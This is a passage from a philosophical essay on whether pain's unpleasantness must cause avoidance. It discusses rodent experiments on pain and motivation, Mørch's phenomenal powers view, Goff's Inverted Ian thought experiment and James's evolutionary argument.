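The mice were indifferent to the cold chamber, whereas mice that had come to want pain would have chosen it. The experiment therefore removed their avoidance without reversing it. Corder and colleagues conclude that they reduced the unpleasantness of the pain and left the sensation intact. If so, they changed the link from sensation to unpleasantness, as in other cases. But the mice would behave the same way if the pain still felt bad and no longer motivated them to act, and they can't report which is true. Philosophers disagree in the same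 way about asymbolia.

The survival of the withdrawal reflex makes many other animal experiments harder to interpret. *Emotional and Motivational Pain Processing* notes that most animal studies of pain measure responses to heat or pressure. If a mouse can jerk its paw away from a pin without minding it, a jerk isn't good evidence that the animal finds something unpleasant.

### Rats that return to a shock

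In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) came closest to producing an animal that wants pain. They put a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire into a rat's chamber. Touching the rod gave the rat a shock of 0.2 to 0.5 milliamps. Whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated neurons in its central amygdala.

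Control rats had the same surgery but no light-sensitive protein, so the laser had no effect. They touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as possible. Many also kicked bedding towards it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. The stimulated rats touched the rod an average of five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They hovered over it between shocks and chewed it, for an average of 81 seconds on the third day, even though chewing shocked their mouths and tongues.

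They were also attracted to reminders of the rod. In a different chamber without the rod, they poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with it. They did this more than three times as often as for a sound from their home cage.

*Wanting what hurts* repeated the experiment and traced the effect to one type of neuron. Rats whose laser activated only neurons with D1 dopamine receptors (one type of molecule through which dopamine acts) received about 14 shocks per session, compared with fewer than two in the control group. Activating every type of neuron in the area produced just as many shocks. Activating either of two other types of neuron produced no attraction, although one of those groups contained only four rats.

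The rats' attraction to the rod depended on the laser and did not last without it. On the fourth day, when the researchers switched the laser off, the rats whose D1 neurons had been stimulated received about two shocks. They received between 11 and 12 the next day, with the laser back on. The rats never got used to living with a reversed response.

### Whether the shocks still hurt

If the laser numbed the rats, their behaviour would show only that rats will investigate a metal rod that doesn't hurt them. Warlow and colleagues give several reasons to think the shocks stayed unpleasant, some stronger than others.

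The rats still flinched at each shock, but the silenced mice show that an animal can flinch at something it no longer minds.

The rats also avoided the rod once the laser was off, but the rod was still electrified that day, so they may have learned to avoid it from new shocks felt without the laser. In Warlow and colleagues' experiment, every stimulated rat touched it at least once, and the chewing nearly stopped after the first shock. In the later experiment, the stimulated rats received an average of two or three shocks before the session ended. Control rats that had never encountered the rod received about three on their first day. The avoidance therefore tells us little about whether the stimulated rats had found the earlier shocks unpleasant.

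A separate experiment on fear provides better evidence on whether the laser made shocks painless. Warlow's team played a tone to eight rats and then gave them an inescapable shock through the floor, with the laser on throughout. Later, without any shocks, the rats froze for longer when the tone came with the laser than when it didn't. In a test without the laser, they also avoided a scent from the shock chamber, while five control rats did not. If the laser had made the shocks painless, these rats should have learned less fear.

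The comparison isn't perfect. The floor shocks were stronger, at 0.75 milliamps. The laser's effects also clearly depended on the situation, since it increased approach in one and fear in the other, and it might have dulled pain in only one of them. Warlow and colleagues accept that a few rats may have had some mouth numbness. The three rats that worked hardest for the laser alone also chewed the rod much longer than the rats that did not work for it.

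The shocks probably still felt bad to most of the rats. If so, the laser changed the link from unpleasantness to motivation, rather than the link from sensation to unpleasantness, which changed in the experiments with salt and with sweet and bitter tastes. A shock that felt bad should have driven the rats away from the rod, but it no longer did.

### The rod or the shock

That change could still be just the removal of a deterrent. *Wanting what hurts* also tested a dummy rod that gave no shock. Stimulated rats touched it 18 to 20 times on average, and control rats about 26 times. When the rod was electrified, stimulated rats touched it about 14 times and control rats fewer than two. Both groups therefore explored a harmless rod freely, but shocks stopped only the control rats from exploring. The number of touches alone suggests that the laser mostly cancelled the deterrent. The comparison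 is rough because the experimenters ended a session once a rat had received 20 shocks.

The chewing is harder to explain as the loss of a deterrent. The rats in Warlow and colleagues' experiment chewed the rod that shocked them but never the dummy rod, even though approaching the dummy turned on the same laser. Both research teams conclude that the shocks contributed to the attraction. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the laser may create a strong attraction only to things that already affect the animal powerfully, whether good or bad. Similarly, rats that received the laser with sugar chose sugar over cocaine almost every time, and rats that received it with cocaine did the opposite.

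Most of the rats don't seem to have put up with the shocks just to get the laser, which is the simplest rival explanation for why they went to the rod. Only 7 of the 29 rats that Warlow's team tested would reliably work for the laser alone. About 60 per cent did in the later experiment, but the others touched the electrified rod nearly as often. The rats could also have got the laser without the shock by stopping a centimetre from the rod, but none did this instead of touching it.

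If the shocks strengthened the rats' attraction to the rod, then something unpleasant helped attract them, which none of the human cases clearly showed. That is still different from seeking the unpleasantness. The shock may have made the rod fascinating while the rats were still after the rod itself, just as a loud noise can make someone look at a car even if they have no interest in noise.

The rats' behaviour fits this. They sniffed the rod closely rather than throwing themselves on it, and some briefly held back a paw as if to avoid the shock, until they got too close and were shocked anyway. Warlow and colleagues therefore distinguish wanting what hurts from "wanting to be hurt", and think their rats showed the first.

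### How to tell what an animal feels

For tastes, researchers can use the "liking" faces that rats made even without dopamine, along with other movements. *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice* reports that quinine makes rats and mice rub their chins and shake their forepaws. Warlow and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stimulating the central amygdala made rats pursue sugar more intensely without increasing their "liking" reactions to it.

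The same method would give a result that is easier to interpret if it used a taste that rats hate instead of the rod. Suppose the laser came on whenever a rat tasted quinine, and the rat began to work for quinine. If it licked its lips as it does for sugar, the quinine would have become pleasant. If it kept rubbing its chin and shaking its paws between trips to the spout, it would be pursuing something it still disliked.

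Facial reactions are limited evidence of whether an animal minds a taste, however. Wang and colleagues noticed that their mice still responded slightly to sweet and bitter tastes without a working amygdala, which they attribute to brainstem reflexes. Such reflexes occur even in animals whose brainstem has been disconnected from the higher parts of the brain. A grimace could therefore be like a flinch, which happens whether or not the animal minds.

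No facial expression is an equally accepted measure for electric shock, so researchers would need to combine other measures. They could check whether a rat licks or guards its paw after leaving the rod, since Corder's mice showed fewer behaviors like these when they stopped minding pain. They could also shock rats in one chamber with the laser on and in another with it off, then later turn off both the laser and the shocks and let the rats choose between the chambers. Rats that avoided both equally would have found the shocks about as bad with the laser as without it.

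To find out whether a rat wanted the shock itself, experimenters would have to separate the shock from the rod. They could train a stimulated rat to use two levers, one that presents a harmless copy of the rod and one that delivers a shock with no rod in sight. A rat that wanted the rod would choose the first. If the rat kept choosing the second, chose stronger shocks over weaker ones, and lost interest when the experimenters numbed its paws, that would be strong evidence that it was seeking pain. If its other behaviour also showed that the pain was as unpleasant as ever, the experimenters would have reversed its motivation in the way the reversal thesis describes.

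## The argument that the feeling of pain itself compels avoidance

Mørch argues in *Phenomenal Powers* that pain is an exception to Hume's claim that nobody can tell what a thing will cause just by inspecting it. On her "phenomenal powers view", pain makes whoever feels it try to avoid it because of how it feels, unless something interferes. She means this to hold in every possible world, not only for human brains. If she is right, the argument that any motivational response can be reversed relies on a false separability premise, because the unpleasantness of a burn could not have had the opposite effect.

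Functionalists reach a similar conclusion more directly, since they count a state as pain only if it does what pain does, such as causing avoidance. Mørch thinks this makes the connection between pain and avoidance trivial, and compares it to electric charge. If being charged just means repelling like charges and attracting opposite ones, then a particle that did neither wouldn't be charged, but we would have learned nothing about what makes particles move. She therefore picks out pain by its feel alone, as someone does when they pinch their arm and think "feeling like *this*". Pain and avoidance are then distinct, and she claims that the feeling makes the avoidance happen.

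Many philosophers influenced by Hume say that one thing causes another simply if the second regularly follows the first. Others think that causes are tied to their effects by laws of nature, which exist independently of the things they govern. On either account, avoidance follows pain in this world, but something else might have followed it in another. Mørch thinks the feeling of pain compels avoidance by itself, without depending on a regularity or a law.

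By "pain" she means ordinary pain, including its unpleasantness. She claims that the feeling compels only an attempt to avoid the pain, so a paralysed man who strains to lift his hand off a stove has done what the feeling compels. Other motives can outweigh this one, as when someone cleans a wound to prevent an infection or accepts a punishment as deserved. In such cases, she says, the other motive, not the pain itself, makes the person endure or pursue the pain.

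The view that pain itself compels avoidance is only about motivation. Even if it is true, someone could try to escape every burn and still judge burns good. But the reversal thesis describes an agent that both seeks burns and approves of them, so the thesis fails if no agent can seek them.

### Three tests

Mørch's tests for whether a property necessitates its effects are inconceivability, prediction and explanation. The first two come from Hume, who used them to argue that no experience reveals a causal power.

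If a cause necessitates its effect, nobody should be able to conceive of the cause without the effect. Mørch asks the reader to imagine stepping on a sharp nail, as vividly as possible, and then to imagine this feeling making someone try to get more of it solely because of how it feels. She finds the second scenario inconceivable.

She grants, however, that at least at first sight we can conceive of a world where pursuit regularly follows pain for no deeper reason, or where an outside law connects them. She also grants that we can conceive of the brain state underlying pain causing pursuit through its physical features, with the feeling playing no part. But she denies that pain could cause pursuit *by feeling as it does*.

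Mørch's test is conditional. If pain causes anything by the way it feels, it causes attempts to avoid it. One might suspect that this follows just from assuming that pain has a power, since anything that necessitates its effects can't have different ones. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch answers with the example of billiard balls. Even if we suppose that they have some causal power, we can still imagine them passing through each other instead of colliding. Assuming that a thing has some power doesn't normally tell us which power it has, but she thinks that with pain it does.

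In a thought experiment, Maya was born unable to feel pain and grew up in isolation. She knows that people call some bodily state "pain", but not that they dislike or avoid it. After being cured, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could predict at once that she and every other creature will try to avoid this feeling, provided she assumes that it has its effects because of how it feels. She wouldn't need to step on several nails and look for a pattern. If she happened to become hungry at the same moment, she wouldn't mistake the hunger for an effect of the pain.

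In another version, Maya is fascinated by the study of experience. She first feels pain when she touches an electrified wire, and she is so determined to observe it that she holds on until the current stops. She never sees the pain make her avoid anything, but Mørch thinks she would infer that it would have done so if she had been less curious.

Maya's brain is ordinary apart from her former condition, so she presumably feels an urge to let go of the wire, and she may be basing her prediction on that urge and not on the pain. A better test would use a second Maya, whose brain is wired so that her first pain comes with a pull towards more of it. If the phenomenal powers view is right and the pain feels as bad to her as to anyone, she could still work out that pain repels, and would find her own behaviour baffling. If Drescher is right that people mistake their own avoidance for a property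 of the pain, she would expect everyone to seek pain. Nobody has been the second Maya, and Mørch accepts that even the original thought experiment strictly shows only what we *think* is predictable.

A causal power should let us understand why its effect follows, without appeal to a law. A physicist explaining why electrons repel each other eventually reaches a law that has no further explanation. Mørch says people avoid pain because it feels like *this*, and she thinks anyone who knows the feeling needs no further explanation. It makes no sense to ask why pain has this repulsive quality, because a feeling without it wouldn't be pain. We can still ask why stepping on a nail hurts and getting a haircut doesn't, but that is a question about what causes pain.

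"Repulsive" literally means "tending to repel", so it may seem to include the effect in the description of the feeling. Mørch replies that she uses the word for the quality that repels. Feelings are hard to describe directly, so people describe them by their effects. Drescher could accept that people talk this way and still think there is only a sensation and a habit of avoiding it.

### The unconditional argument

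Mørch builds two arguments on these tests. The bolder one drops the "if":

1. Some feelings are *ideally* inconceivable without their particular effects, allow people to predict those effects from a single experience, and explain them without laws.
2. If a property meets these conditions, it necessitates its effects and is therefore a causal power.
3. So some feelings are causal powers.

Something is ideally inconceivable if a reasoner with no relevant limitations could not conceive of it, as with a largest prime number. To defend the first premise, Mørch has to explain why pain without avoidance seems conceivable to the rest of us. She suggests that people who think they are imagining it may be leaving out the unpleasantness, or imagining the whole pain too faintly to notice its power. Being in pain doesn't help much, because a pain strong enough to make its power obvious is too distracting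 to study. She speculates that an ideal observer, perhaps someone highly skilled in meditation, could attend to the pain calmly and confirm the connection between pain and avoidance.

This could be true, but it would mean that almost no one can make the decisive observation. Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, adds that it undermines a common argument against physicalism, the view that conscious states are physical. The argument is that if pain were really the firing of C-fibres, attending to a pain would reveal this, and it plainly doesn't. But if ordinary attention can miss pain's causal nature, a physicalist can say that it misses pain's physical nature too. Mørch has replied that people might reason ideally about one aspect of pain and not another. Goff accepts that this is coherent but thinks she needs to give a reason for treating the two differently.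 The objection doesn't affect someone who accepts the phenomenal powers view and doesn't object to physicalism.

### The conditional argument

The more cautious argument keeps the "if":

1. *Assuming that they necessitate some effects*, some feelings are inconceivable without their particular effects, and they predict and explain those effects.
2. If so, we have a positive conception of how these feelings could necessitate their effects.
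3. If we have such a conception, the feelings actually do necessitate their effects.
4. So some feelings are causal powers.

We have a positive conception of something when we can imagine it in concrete detail. Finding no contradiction in it isn't enough. Mørch's example is a colour brighter than yellow that isn't white. The description isn't obviously contradictory, but nobody can picture the colour, so we have little reason to think it possible. With pain, she argues, we can picture exactly how the feeling would compel avoidance.

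The third premise moves from what pain *could* do to what it does, and Mørch offers two ways to support it. One relies on a general argument for causal powers, that the world's regularities would be a colossal coincidence if nothing made them happen. The usual reply is that nobody has any idea what such a power would be like, and pain would supply the missing example. The other relies on appearances. Pain seems to force people to try to escape it, and we should trust appearances unless we have reason to doubt them. (She also argues that the view best explains why pain goes with avoidance at all and why evolution attached it to harm.)

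The general argument supports the existence of causal powers, but not necessarily in feelings. A physicalist could say that all the powers belong to neurons. Mørch answers that no physical property passes her tests, so the physicalist would be relying on powers of a completely unknown kind. She therefore thinks her view points towards panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience, or a variant on which they have properties closely related to experience. Readers who find panpsychism too hard to believe may prefer to accept powers of an unknown kind.

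The unpleasantness of pain may not cause everything it seems to cause. Carruthers argues that the urge to protect an injury doesn't come from the unpleasantness. If so, the unpleasantness only accompanies that urge, even though it seems to cause it. The unpleasantness could still influence decisions, but people would be wrong about some of its effects.

Without the third premise, the conditional argument does not refute the reversal thesis. Pain would compel avoidance in any world where feelings act by their own nature, but in other worlds a law could attach the same pain to pursuit. To rule out those other worlds, Mørch needs pain to have its power essentially. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, she says that if pain has such a power, it arguably has it necessarily, so the other worlds are conceivable only at first sight. Whether her concession about outside laws is real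 therefore depends on whether the phenomenal powers view is true.

### Other explanations of the connection

Mørch suggests concentrating on the raw feeling of pain, if necessary by pinching oneself. She finds that this strengthens the impression that pain causing pursuit is inconceivable. If the impression arose because people include avoidance in what they mean by "pain" without noticing, attending to the feeling should weaken it.

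But a pinch also produces some aversion, which could strengthen the impression for another reason. Hume thought that causes and effects seem necessarily connected only because we are used to finding them together. The association might also be innate. Mørch mentions research suggesting that small children expect one object to move another only by touching it, before they could have learned this from experience. Natural selection would have favored a firm expectation about pain even more strongly.

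Mørch replies, first, that people can break other associations in imagination. For example, they can picture one object moving another from a distance, even though it looks wrong. Second, other associations feel like brute facts, whereas the connection between pain and avoidance seems to make sense. A critic might answer that the association between pain and avoidance is just much stronger. But Mørch points out that people easily conceive of pain leading to pursuit once they suppose that an outside law is responsible. An association strong enough to stop people from imagining pain without avoidance should stop them from imagining that too.

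This is her best reply, but it has a gap. Someone can consider an outside law while thinking about pain abstractly, as one item in a pattern, but considering whether pain could attract *by feeling like that* requires bringing the feeling vividly to mind, and the aversion comes with it. The association might be active only in the second exercise, which would explain why only that one fails.

Desire theorists would explain the connection between pain and avoidance by saying that unpleasantness is just the wish for a sensation to stop. Mørch gives the familiar reply that people want pain to stop because it feels bad, and adds that her own view explains the wish as a result of the bad feeling. She also doesn't think avoidance depends on believing that pain is dangerous, since people take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless and accept the small risk of an anaesthetic at the dentist's.

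Mørch accepts Grahek's view that the pain of patients with pain asymbolia isn't unpleasant, so she doesn't treat the condition as a counterexample, although it looks like a direct one. She compares their experience to eating with a cold. Flavour combines taste and smell, though it seems to be a single experience, and someone who has lost the smell may still say that the food has a dull flavour. Similarly, an asymbolia patient can correctly call the experience pain even though the part that repels is missing. Mørch says that if asymbolic pain felt exactly like normal pain, this would "strongly indicate" that her view is false. The patients' own reports support her view, though it is uncertain how much weight they deserve.

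### Goff's reply that pursuing pain is irrational, not impossible

Goff tried the same thought experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. He finds it "perfectly conceivable" that pain, by its own nature, would make people pursue it. When he attends to how pain feels, he finds no necessary connection between the feeling and any behaviour.

He agrees that a creature drawn to its own pain is a very strange idea, and that he has to explain why. In his view, pain necessarily gives a creature a reason to avoid it, so a creature that pursued pain would be deeply irrational, and people mistake this irrationality for impossibility. They may also assume without noticing that the creature they are imagining is rational, which guarantees that it will avoid pain unless it has a reason not to.

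Goff supports this by comparing pain with colour. People don't find it absurd that someone's colour experiences might be swapped. Yet colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pain, so if causal powers explained the absurdity in the pain case, swapped colours should seem absurd too. Goff suggests that they don't seem absurd because how red looks has little bearing on what is rational.

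Mørch can reject the assumption that colours are just as powerful. She thinks colour experiences may have no power to motivate on their own, or powers so weak that stronger feelings always override them. That would explain why swapping them seems harmless.

Mørch also replies to the main proposal. Pain could be connected to avoidance both rationally and causally, so establishing the rational connection doesn't rule out the causal one. And if people were only confusing irrationality with impossibility, then supposing that pain isn't bad and that nobody has any reason to avoid it should make it easier to conceive of pain causing pursuit by the way it feels. She finds that it doesn't. Defining a rational creature as one that avoids pain would make a rational pain-seeker impossible by definition, but she would then return to the original question by asking whether a creature that isn't rational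 in this sense is conceivable.

Mørch and Goff have both attended carefully to the feeling of pain, but Mørch finds it inconceivable that this feeling would make someone pursue it, while Goff finds this easy to conceive. At least one of them must be wrong about what they can conceive. The inconceivability test can't settle which, because both have already applied it and reached opposite results.

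Goff also suggests a different account of how pain has effects, in which each pain is one aspect of a larger state, "pain+", whose other aspects nobody can experience. The whole state necessarily causes avoidance, and the feeling is only part of the cause. Goff admits that the account isn't entirely satisfying, since we have no idea what the hidden aspects are. It leaves much more room for the reversal thesis than Mørch's view does. If the feeling has its effects only in combination with something else, then the same feeling combined with something different might lead to pursuit. The resulting agent would suffer and seek more suffering, and would be badly irrational by Goff's standards.

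Pautz (2014), reviewing Harold Langsam's *The Wonder of Consciousness*, suggests a position between these two. Langsam holds that severe pain necessarily produces at least a disposition to want it to stop, and Pautz suggests explaining this necessity through reasons. Intense pain gives a person a strong reason to want relief. On some theories, such as Lewis's, a person's desires are those assigned by the best overall interpretation of their behaviour and experience, and the best interpretation makes the person as rational as possible. Someone in agony would then count as wanting relief almost whatever they did. If a rewired person pressed a hand to a stove, an interpreter would look for some other aim before concluding that the person wanted to suffer. But an interpretation also has to fit the behaviour, so if the person kept returning to the stove and no other aim fitted, the interpreter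 might have to accept the irrational desire.

Timothy Sprigge argued in 1987 that pain by its nature tends to promote activity that will remove it, partly because it would be so odd for anyone to act otherwise. Rachels replied, much as Goff later did, that acting otherwise would be odd because pain is bad. Pallies (2022), in *The Pleasure Problem and the Spriggean Solution*, accepts Rachels's reply and repairs the argument by dropping the appeal to oddness. Itchy people are disposed to scratch, thirsty people to drink and tired people to rest. Pallies argues that the best explanation of so many reliable pairings is that anyone who has the feeling necessarily has the disposition. If the pairings were only a feature of human psychology, then for all we know there might be creatures that itch intensely day and night and never feel any inclination to scratch.

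A defender of the reversal thesis can say that such creatures are impossible under our laws of nature but possible under others. Pallies calls this the most promising alternative, but replies that an itch with no tendency even to try to scratch is much harder to imagine than lightning without thunder. This reply depends on what we can imagine, which is disputed. Pallies also counts two experiences as the same kind only if everything about them feels the same, including any felt wish for a burn to stop. It may be impossible to have that wish without being disposed to escape, but this wouldn't show that the unpleasantness alone brings the disposition.

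### Whether new wiring would count as interference

Suppose an engineer rewires a woman so that she keeps returning to a hot stove, even though the burns feel as bad as ever. A defender of the phenomenal powers view could describe her in several ways, depending on what the engineer did.

The engineer may have added a craving for burns. This is plainly interference, since the craving is an additional motive that overrides the aversion. On Mørch's view, the craving sends the woman to the stove while the pain continues to repel her, so she would both want the burn and dread it.

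The engineer may instead have changed only what her muscles do, so that trying to pull her hand away pushes it down. Mørch's view allows this without appealing to interference, because the pain still makes her try to escape.

The hard case is one where an engineer disconnects unpleasantness from attempts to avoid it and connects it to attempts at pursuit instead. The agent then has no aversion for a craving to override. Mørch's *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?* defines interference as the presence of other powers directed at a different result, so a missing connection, which isn't a power, doesn't count as interference.

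Mørch could treat the old wiring as a background condition, since she already allows that pain may need some background conditions to compel avoidance. For example, a person with an incurable headache may eventually stop trying to get rid of it, because people can't try to do what they believe to be impossible. But adding the wiring as a condition would make her view uninteresting. Pain would then compel avoidance only in brains that connect pain to avoidance, and Drescher could agree with that.

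Mørch discusses meditators who say they have learned not to be averse to pain. She thinks meditation may change the pain, remove only the fear that accompanies it, or produce a bliss that overwhelms it. But she accepts that pain which felt normal and came with "absolutely no inclination to avoid it" would be incompatible with her view. Her view therefore seems to imply that interference could stop people from trying to escape pain that feels normal, but couldn't remove their inclination to avoid it.

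On this view, if the burn feels the same to the rewired woman, she must still be inclined to escape it, however weak that inclination is compared with her new motives. If she has no such inclination, either the burn feels different or the view is false. An engineer could add a new response to the burn but could not replace the old one. The behavior of the rats that returned to the electrified rod is at least consistent with this, since some of them briefly held back a paw before touching it.

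Mørch's concession about outside laws matters here too. Suppose a law, or some mechanism unconnected with the feeling, could make an agent pursue pain. Mørch would say that the agent isn't drawn by what the pain is like, so its pursuit is more like a compulsion. But the agent could still want the pain without any further benefit, which is what wanting something for its own sake has meant here. The motivational half of the reversal thesis would then be true in the broadest sense of "can". To avoid this conclusion, Mørch has to say that even a law can only override the pain's own power, which again requires pain to have that power in every possible world.

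### Whether "unless something interferes" makes the view untestable

Pautz finds necessities of this sort plausible but warns that they are hard to state precisely without making them trivial or open to counterexamples. For example, "pain causes avoidance unless something interferes" could easily amount to "pain causes avoidance except when it doesn't". Mørch replies that her claim avoids this problem because she defines interference in terms of other powers, not the failure of the prediction.

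The definition keeps the claim from being a truism, but to test the claim we also need to be able to find whatever interferes with avoidance. Mørch gives the example of a dropped metal object that doesn't fall because a strong magnet hangs above it. Gravity is still testable, since anyone can find the magnet, measure it and take it away. The claim about pain would be much harder to test if the only evidence of an interfering motive were that someone had failed to avoid pain.

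Cravings can sometimes be detected by their effects as pain gets worse. Suppose one burn has an unpleasantness of 3 and another of 8, and a person's aversion to each is equally strong. The table shows the net pull towards each burn under three kinds of wiring, where negative numbers mean a pull away.

| Wiring | Burn of 3 | Burn of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion intact, with a fixed craving of 5 | +2 | −3 |
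| Aversion intact, with a craving twice as strong as the unpleasantness | +3 | +8 |
| Aversion replaced by an equally strong attraction | +3 | +8 |

A person with a craving of fixed strength seeks a mild burn but avoids a severe one, which shows that the aversion remains. But an engineer could make the craving grow with the unpleasantness, and the person would then behave exactly like someone whose response to pain had been replaced.

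The engineer could tell the last two people apart by blocking the new circuit without repairing anything else. The person with the growing craving would lose it but keep the aversion, and so would pull away from both burns. The person whose aversion had been replaced would become indifferent. Switching off the laser couldn't test this in the rats, because it returned them to their ordinary wiring whichever change the laser had made.

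If blocking the circuit left the person indifferent, Mørch could no longer point to a hidden craving, but she could still say that the burn had stopped being unpleasant. If the person insisted that it felt as bad as before, she could answer, as she does about meditators, that people aren't infallible observers of their own experience. That answer is fair for one person, but it would be much less convincing if many people, with no craving left to block, said the burns felt as awful as ever, still screamed at them, and reported no inclination to make them stop.

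## Imagined creatures that pursue pain and avoid pleasure

Inverted Ian is Goff's character from a universe where pain attracts and pleasure repels. He is in agony whenever he eats, drinks or has sex, and the agony drives him to do more of it. He doesn't endure the pain to stay alive or for any other purpose. If someone stabs him, he feels wonderful but tries to get away, so an observer would notice nothing odd about him.

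The rewired person at the stove feels the same pain from a burn as other people do, but touches the stove again to feel more of it. Ian, a character Goff imagines, pulls his hand away like anyone else, because two links are reversed in him. Things that feel good to other people feel terrible to Ian, and terrible feelings attract him, so the two reversals cancel out in his behaviour.

### Why evolution would not remove him

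People often tell Goff that evolution rules out a creature like Ian. He replies that if we lived in Ian's universe, we would have evolved to be like him. Natural selection depends on what creatures do, and a creature that eats and avoids injury can survive no matter how eating feels.

| Creature | Eating feels | Burns feel | It pursues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pleasant | Painful | Pleasure | Eats and avoids burns |
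| Feelings swapped | Painful | Pleasant | Pleasure | Starves and seeks burns |
| Responses swapped | Pleasant | Painful | Pain | Starves and seeks burns |
| Both swapped (Ian) | Painful | Pleasant | Pain | Eats and avoids burns |

If the laws of nature make pain repel creatures, ordinary creatures outlive those with swapped feelings, but if the laws make pain attract them, creatures like Ian outlive those that enjoy their food. Selection matches feelings to the laws in each universe, but it can't change the laws.

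Ian pursues his pain, but the reversal thesis also requires an agent that judges its pain good. If Ian behaves exactly as we do, he must talk as we do, so he says the soup is delicious while it torments him. If a judgement is just whatever brain state produces such remarks, Ian judges his agony good and comes close to the agent the thesis describes. But if a judgement has to be a conscious thought, Goff's story doesn't specify what Ian thinks, and he might be horrified to hear himself praising the soup.

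### Goff's inconsistent triad

Goff finds Ian absurd and offers two possible explanations. The description of Ian may contain a contradiction, as "married bachelor" does. Or Ian may be absurd because he does the opposite of what he has reason to do. The first explanation requires functionalism about feelings, in the strict form on which "pain" simply means a state that plays a certain role in behaviour. The second requires value realism, because it says that pain gives Ian a reason to avoid it whatever his attitude. Goff concludes that these three claims can't all be true:

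1. Functionalism about feelings is false.
2. Value realism is false.
3. Inverted Ian is absurd.

He uses the triad against people who think feelings are more than their roles in behaviour but deny that anything is objectively good or bad. He thinks they have to give up one of these views.

A functionalist can say that the state that makes Ian eat isn't pain, and that Goff has therefore described an ordinary man in misleading words. But a storyteller could identify Ian's pain by its feel alone, as Mørch does, and the story would still seem strange but not contradictory.

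Goff gives up the second claim. His explanation treats Ian as irrational, and only an agent that could exist can be irrational. A value realist who explains Ian's absurdity in this way therefore accepts that pain could attract an agent, at least in a universe with different laws.

The triad is inconsistent only if Goff's two explanations are the only ones, and Mørch's phenomenal powers view is a third. On that view, the feeling of pain makes it impossible for pain to attract, even though "pain attracts" isn't a contradiction in terms. Someone who agreed with Mørch could therefore reject both functionalism and value realism and still call Ian absurd.

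Readers of Goff's essay suggest two more explanations for why Ian seems absurd. One is that he may seem strange only because he is unfamiliar, like a tree with blue leaves. This seems too weak, since most people could get used to blue leaves quickly, whereas a man whose agony makes him ask for more stays strange however long one thinks about him. The other is that Ian is absurd only by certain people's standards, which someone who rejects value realism would say about any such verdict.

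The second suggestion is stronger if the standards are Ian's own. If he hates the pain of eating and wants more than anything for it to stop, he is acting against his own strongest wish, and a person can call that irrational without believing in objective value. But if Ian wants the pain, this explanation doesn't apply. An opponent of value realism would then have to say that Ian merely has unusual tastes, and Goff would reply that Ian still seems absurd.

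The remaining option is to deny that Ian is absurd. People who take it can point out that if the inhabitants of Ian's universe behave exactly as we do, Goff has a counterpart there who has written an identical essay. By "pain" the counterpart presumably means the state that injuries cause and people flee, which in that universe is pleasure. So the creature he finds absurd, who is drawn to "pain" when he eats, is enjoying his dinner, just as people do here. If the same impression of absurdity arises whichever way feelings and behaviour are connected, it is poor evidence about which connection is absurd. Goff could answer that he knows how agony feels when he considers Ian, and that his counterpart has something quite different in mind, but the counterpart would express the same confidence in the same words.

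### James and the evolutionary argument

The puzzle about Ian is part of the wider puzzle of why feelings match behaviour at all. William James raised it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) as an objection to what philosophers now call epiphenomenalism, the theory that feelings have no effect on what the body does. Harmful things such as starvation, suffocation and burns are generally unpleasant, he observed, while beneficial things such as food and rest are pleasant. Natural selection could explain this if feelings influenced behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating and held its head under water would die within four or five minutes. But if feelings did nothing, James could not see why burning "might not give thrills of delight" and breathing cause agony.

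Mørch compares this with a simpler argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that consciousness could not have evolved if it were useless. That argument fails because useless features often evolve as by-products of useful ones. For example, bones are white because of what they are made of, and their whiteness does nothing for the animal. James's argument survives this objection because he was asking why pleasure and pain, if they are by-products, match the body's needs so well.

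James's argument has a different weakness, which the philosophers William Robinson and Joseph Corabi identified. James compared an ordinary animal with one whose feelings were swapped, and assumed that pleasure attracts. If feelings affect behaviour but pain attracts, selection produces creatures like Ian. The claim that feelings have effects doesn't by itself favour either outcome. Saying that each feeling is identical to some physical state doesn't help either, because pain might have turned out to be a state that causes pursuit. The match between feelings and needs is therefore a problem for nearly everyone, and James was wrong to think that it counted especially against epiphenomenalism.

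A philosopher could add a law that pain causes avoidance and pleasure causes pursuit. Mørch objects that this explanation is as complicated as the facts it explains, and doesn't explain why the law holds. She thinks the phenomenal powers view does better. The view is only that feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. It doesn't specify those effects, but anyone who knows how pain feels can work out what it causes. On this view, creatures like Ian are impossible, and natural selection only has to eliminate animals whose feelings are swapped.

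Mørch also considers whether the match could be luck. She looks for another explanation because the match is fairly improbable. Pain might just as easily have accompanied food as injury, or something neutral such as seeing colours, so she puts the chance of a different arrangement at more than one half. She doesn't think the match needs explaining just because it is fortunate. If someone wins a lottery ten times in a row, we suspect cheating because we know that people like to win, but if we could rule out cheating, chance would be a reasonable explanation.

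The match is less probable the more separate coincidences it requires. If a single law determines whether pain repels, attracts or does neither, and each is equally likely, the actual arrangement had a one in three chance. If ten situations, such as burning, starving and resting, each had to acquire the right feeling independently at those same odds, the chance would be one in 59,049. Nobody knows which calculation is closer to the truth.

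In her later harmony argument, Mørch leaves evolution out and asks why pain leads to avoidance. She again favours phenomenal powers, but on her view pain compels only an *attempt* to avoid it, so she needs a second principle, that attempts tend to cause the actions they aim at. Without this principle, there could be another version of Ian whose pain still repels him and who tries desperately to stop eating, but whose every attempt lifts the spoon to his mouth. He would look just as normal as the original. Mørch suggests that her view may eventually explain the second principle too, if efforts have powers of their own.

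### Whether the match could be learned

The match might instead develop during each person's life. On this proposal, the sensation of a burn is at first neither good nor bad. Burns come with damage, so a child's brain learns to interpret the sensation as bad, much as a laboratory animal learns to dread a light that comes before a shock. The unpleasantness is this learned interpretation. Each child's brain produces the match anew, so it doesn't have to come from evolution or from the nature of the feeling.

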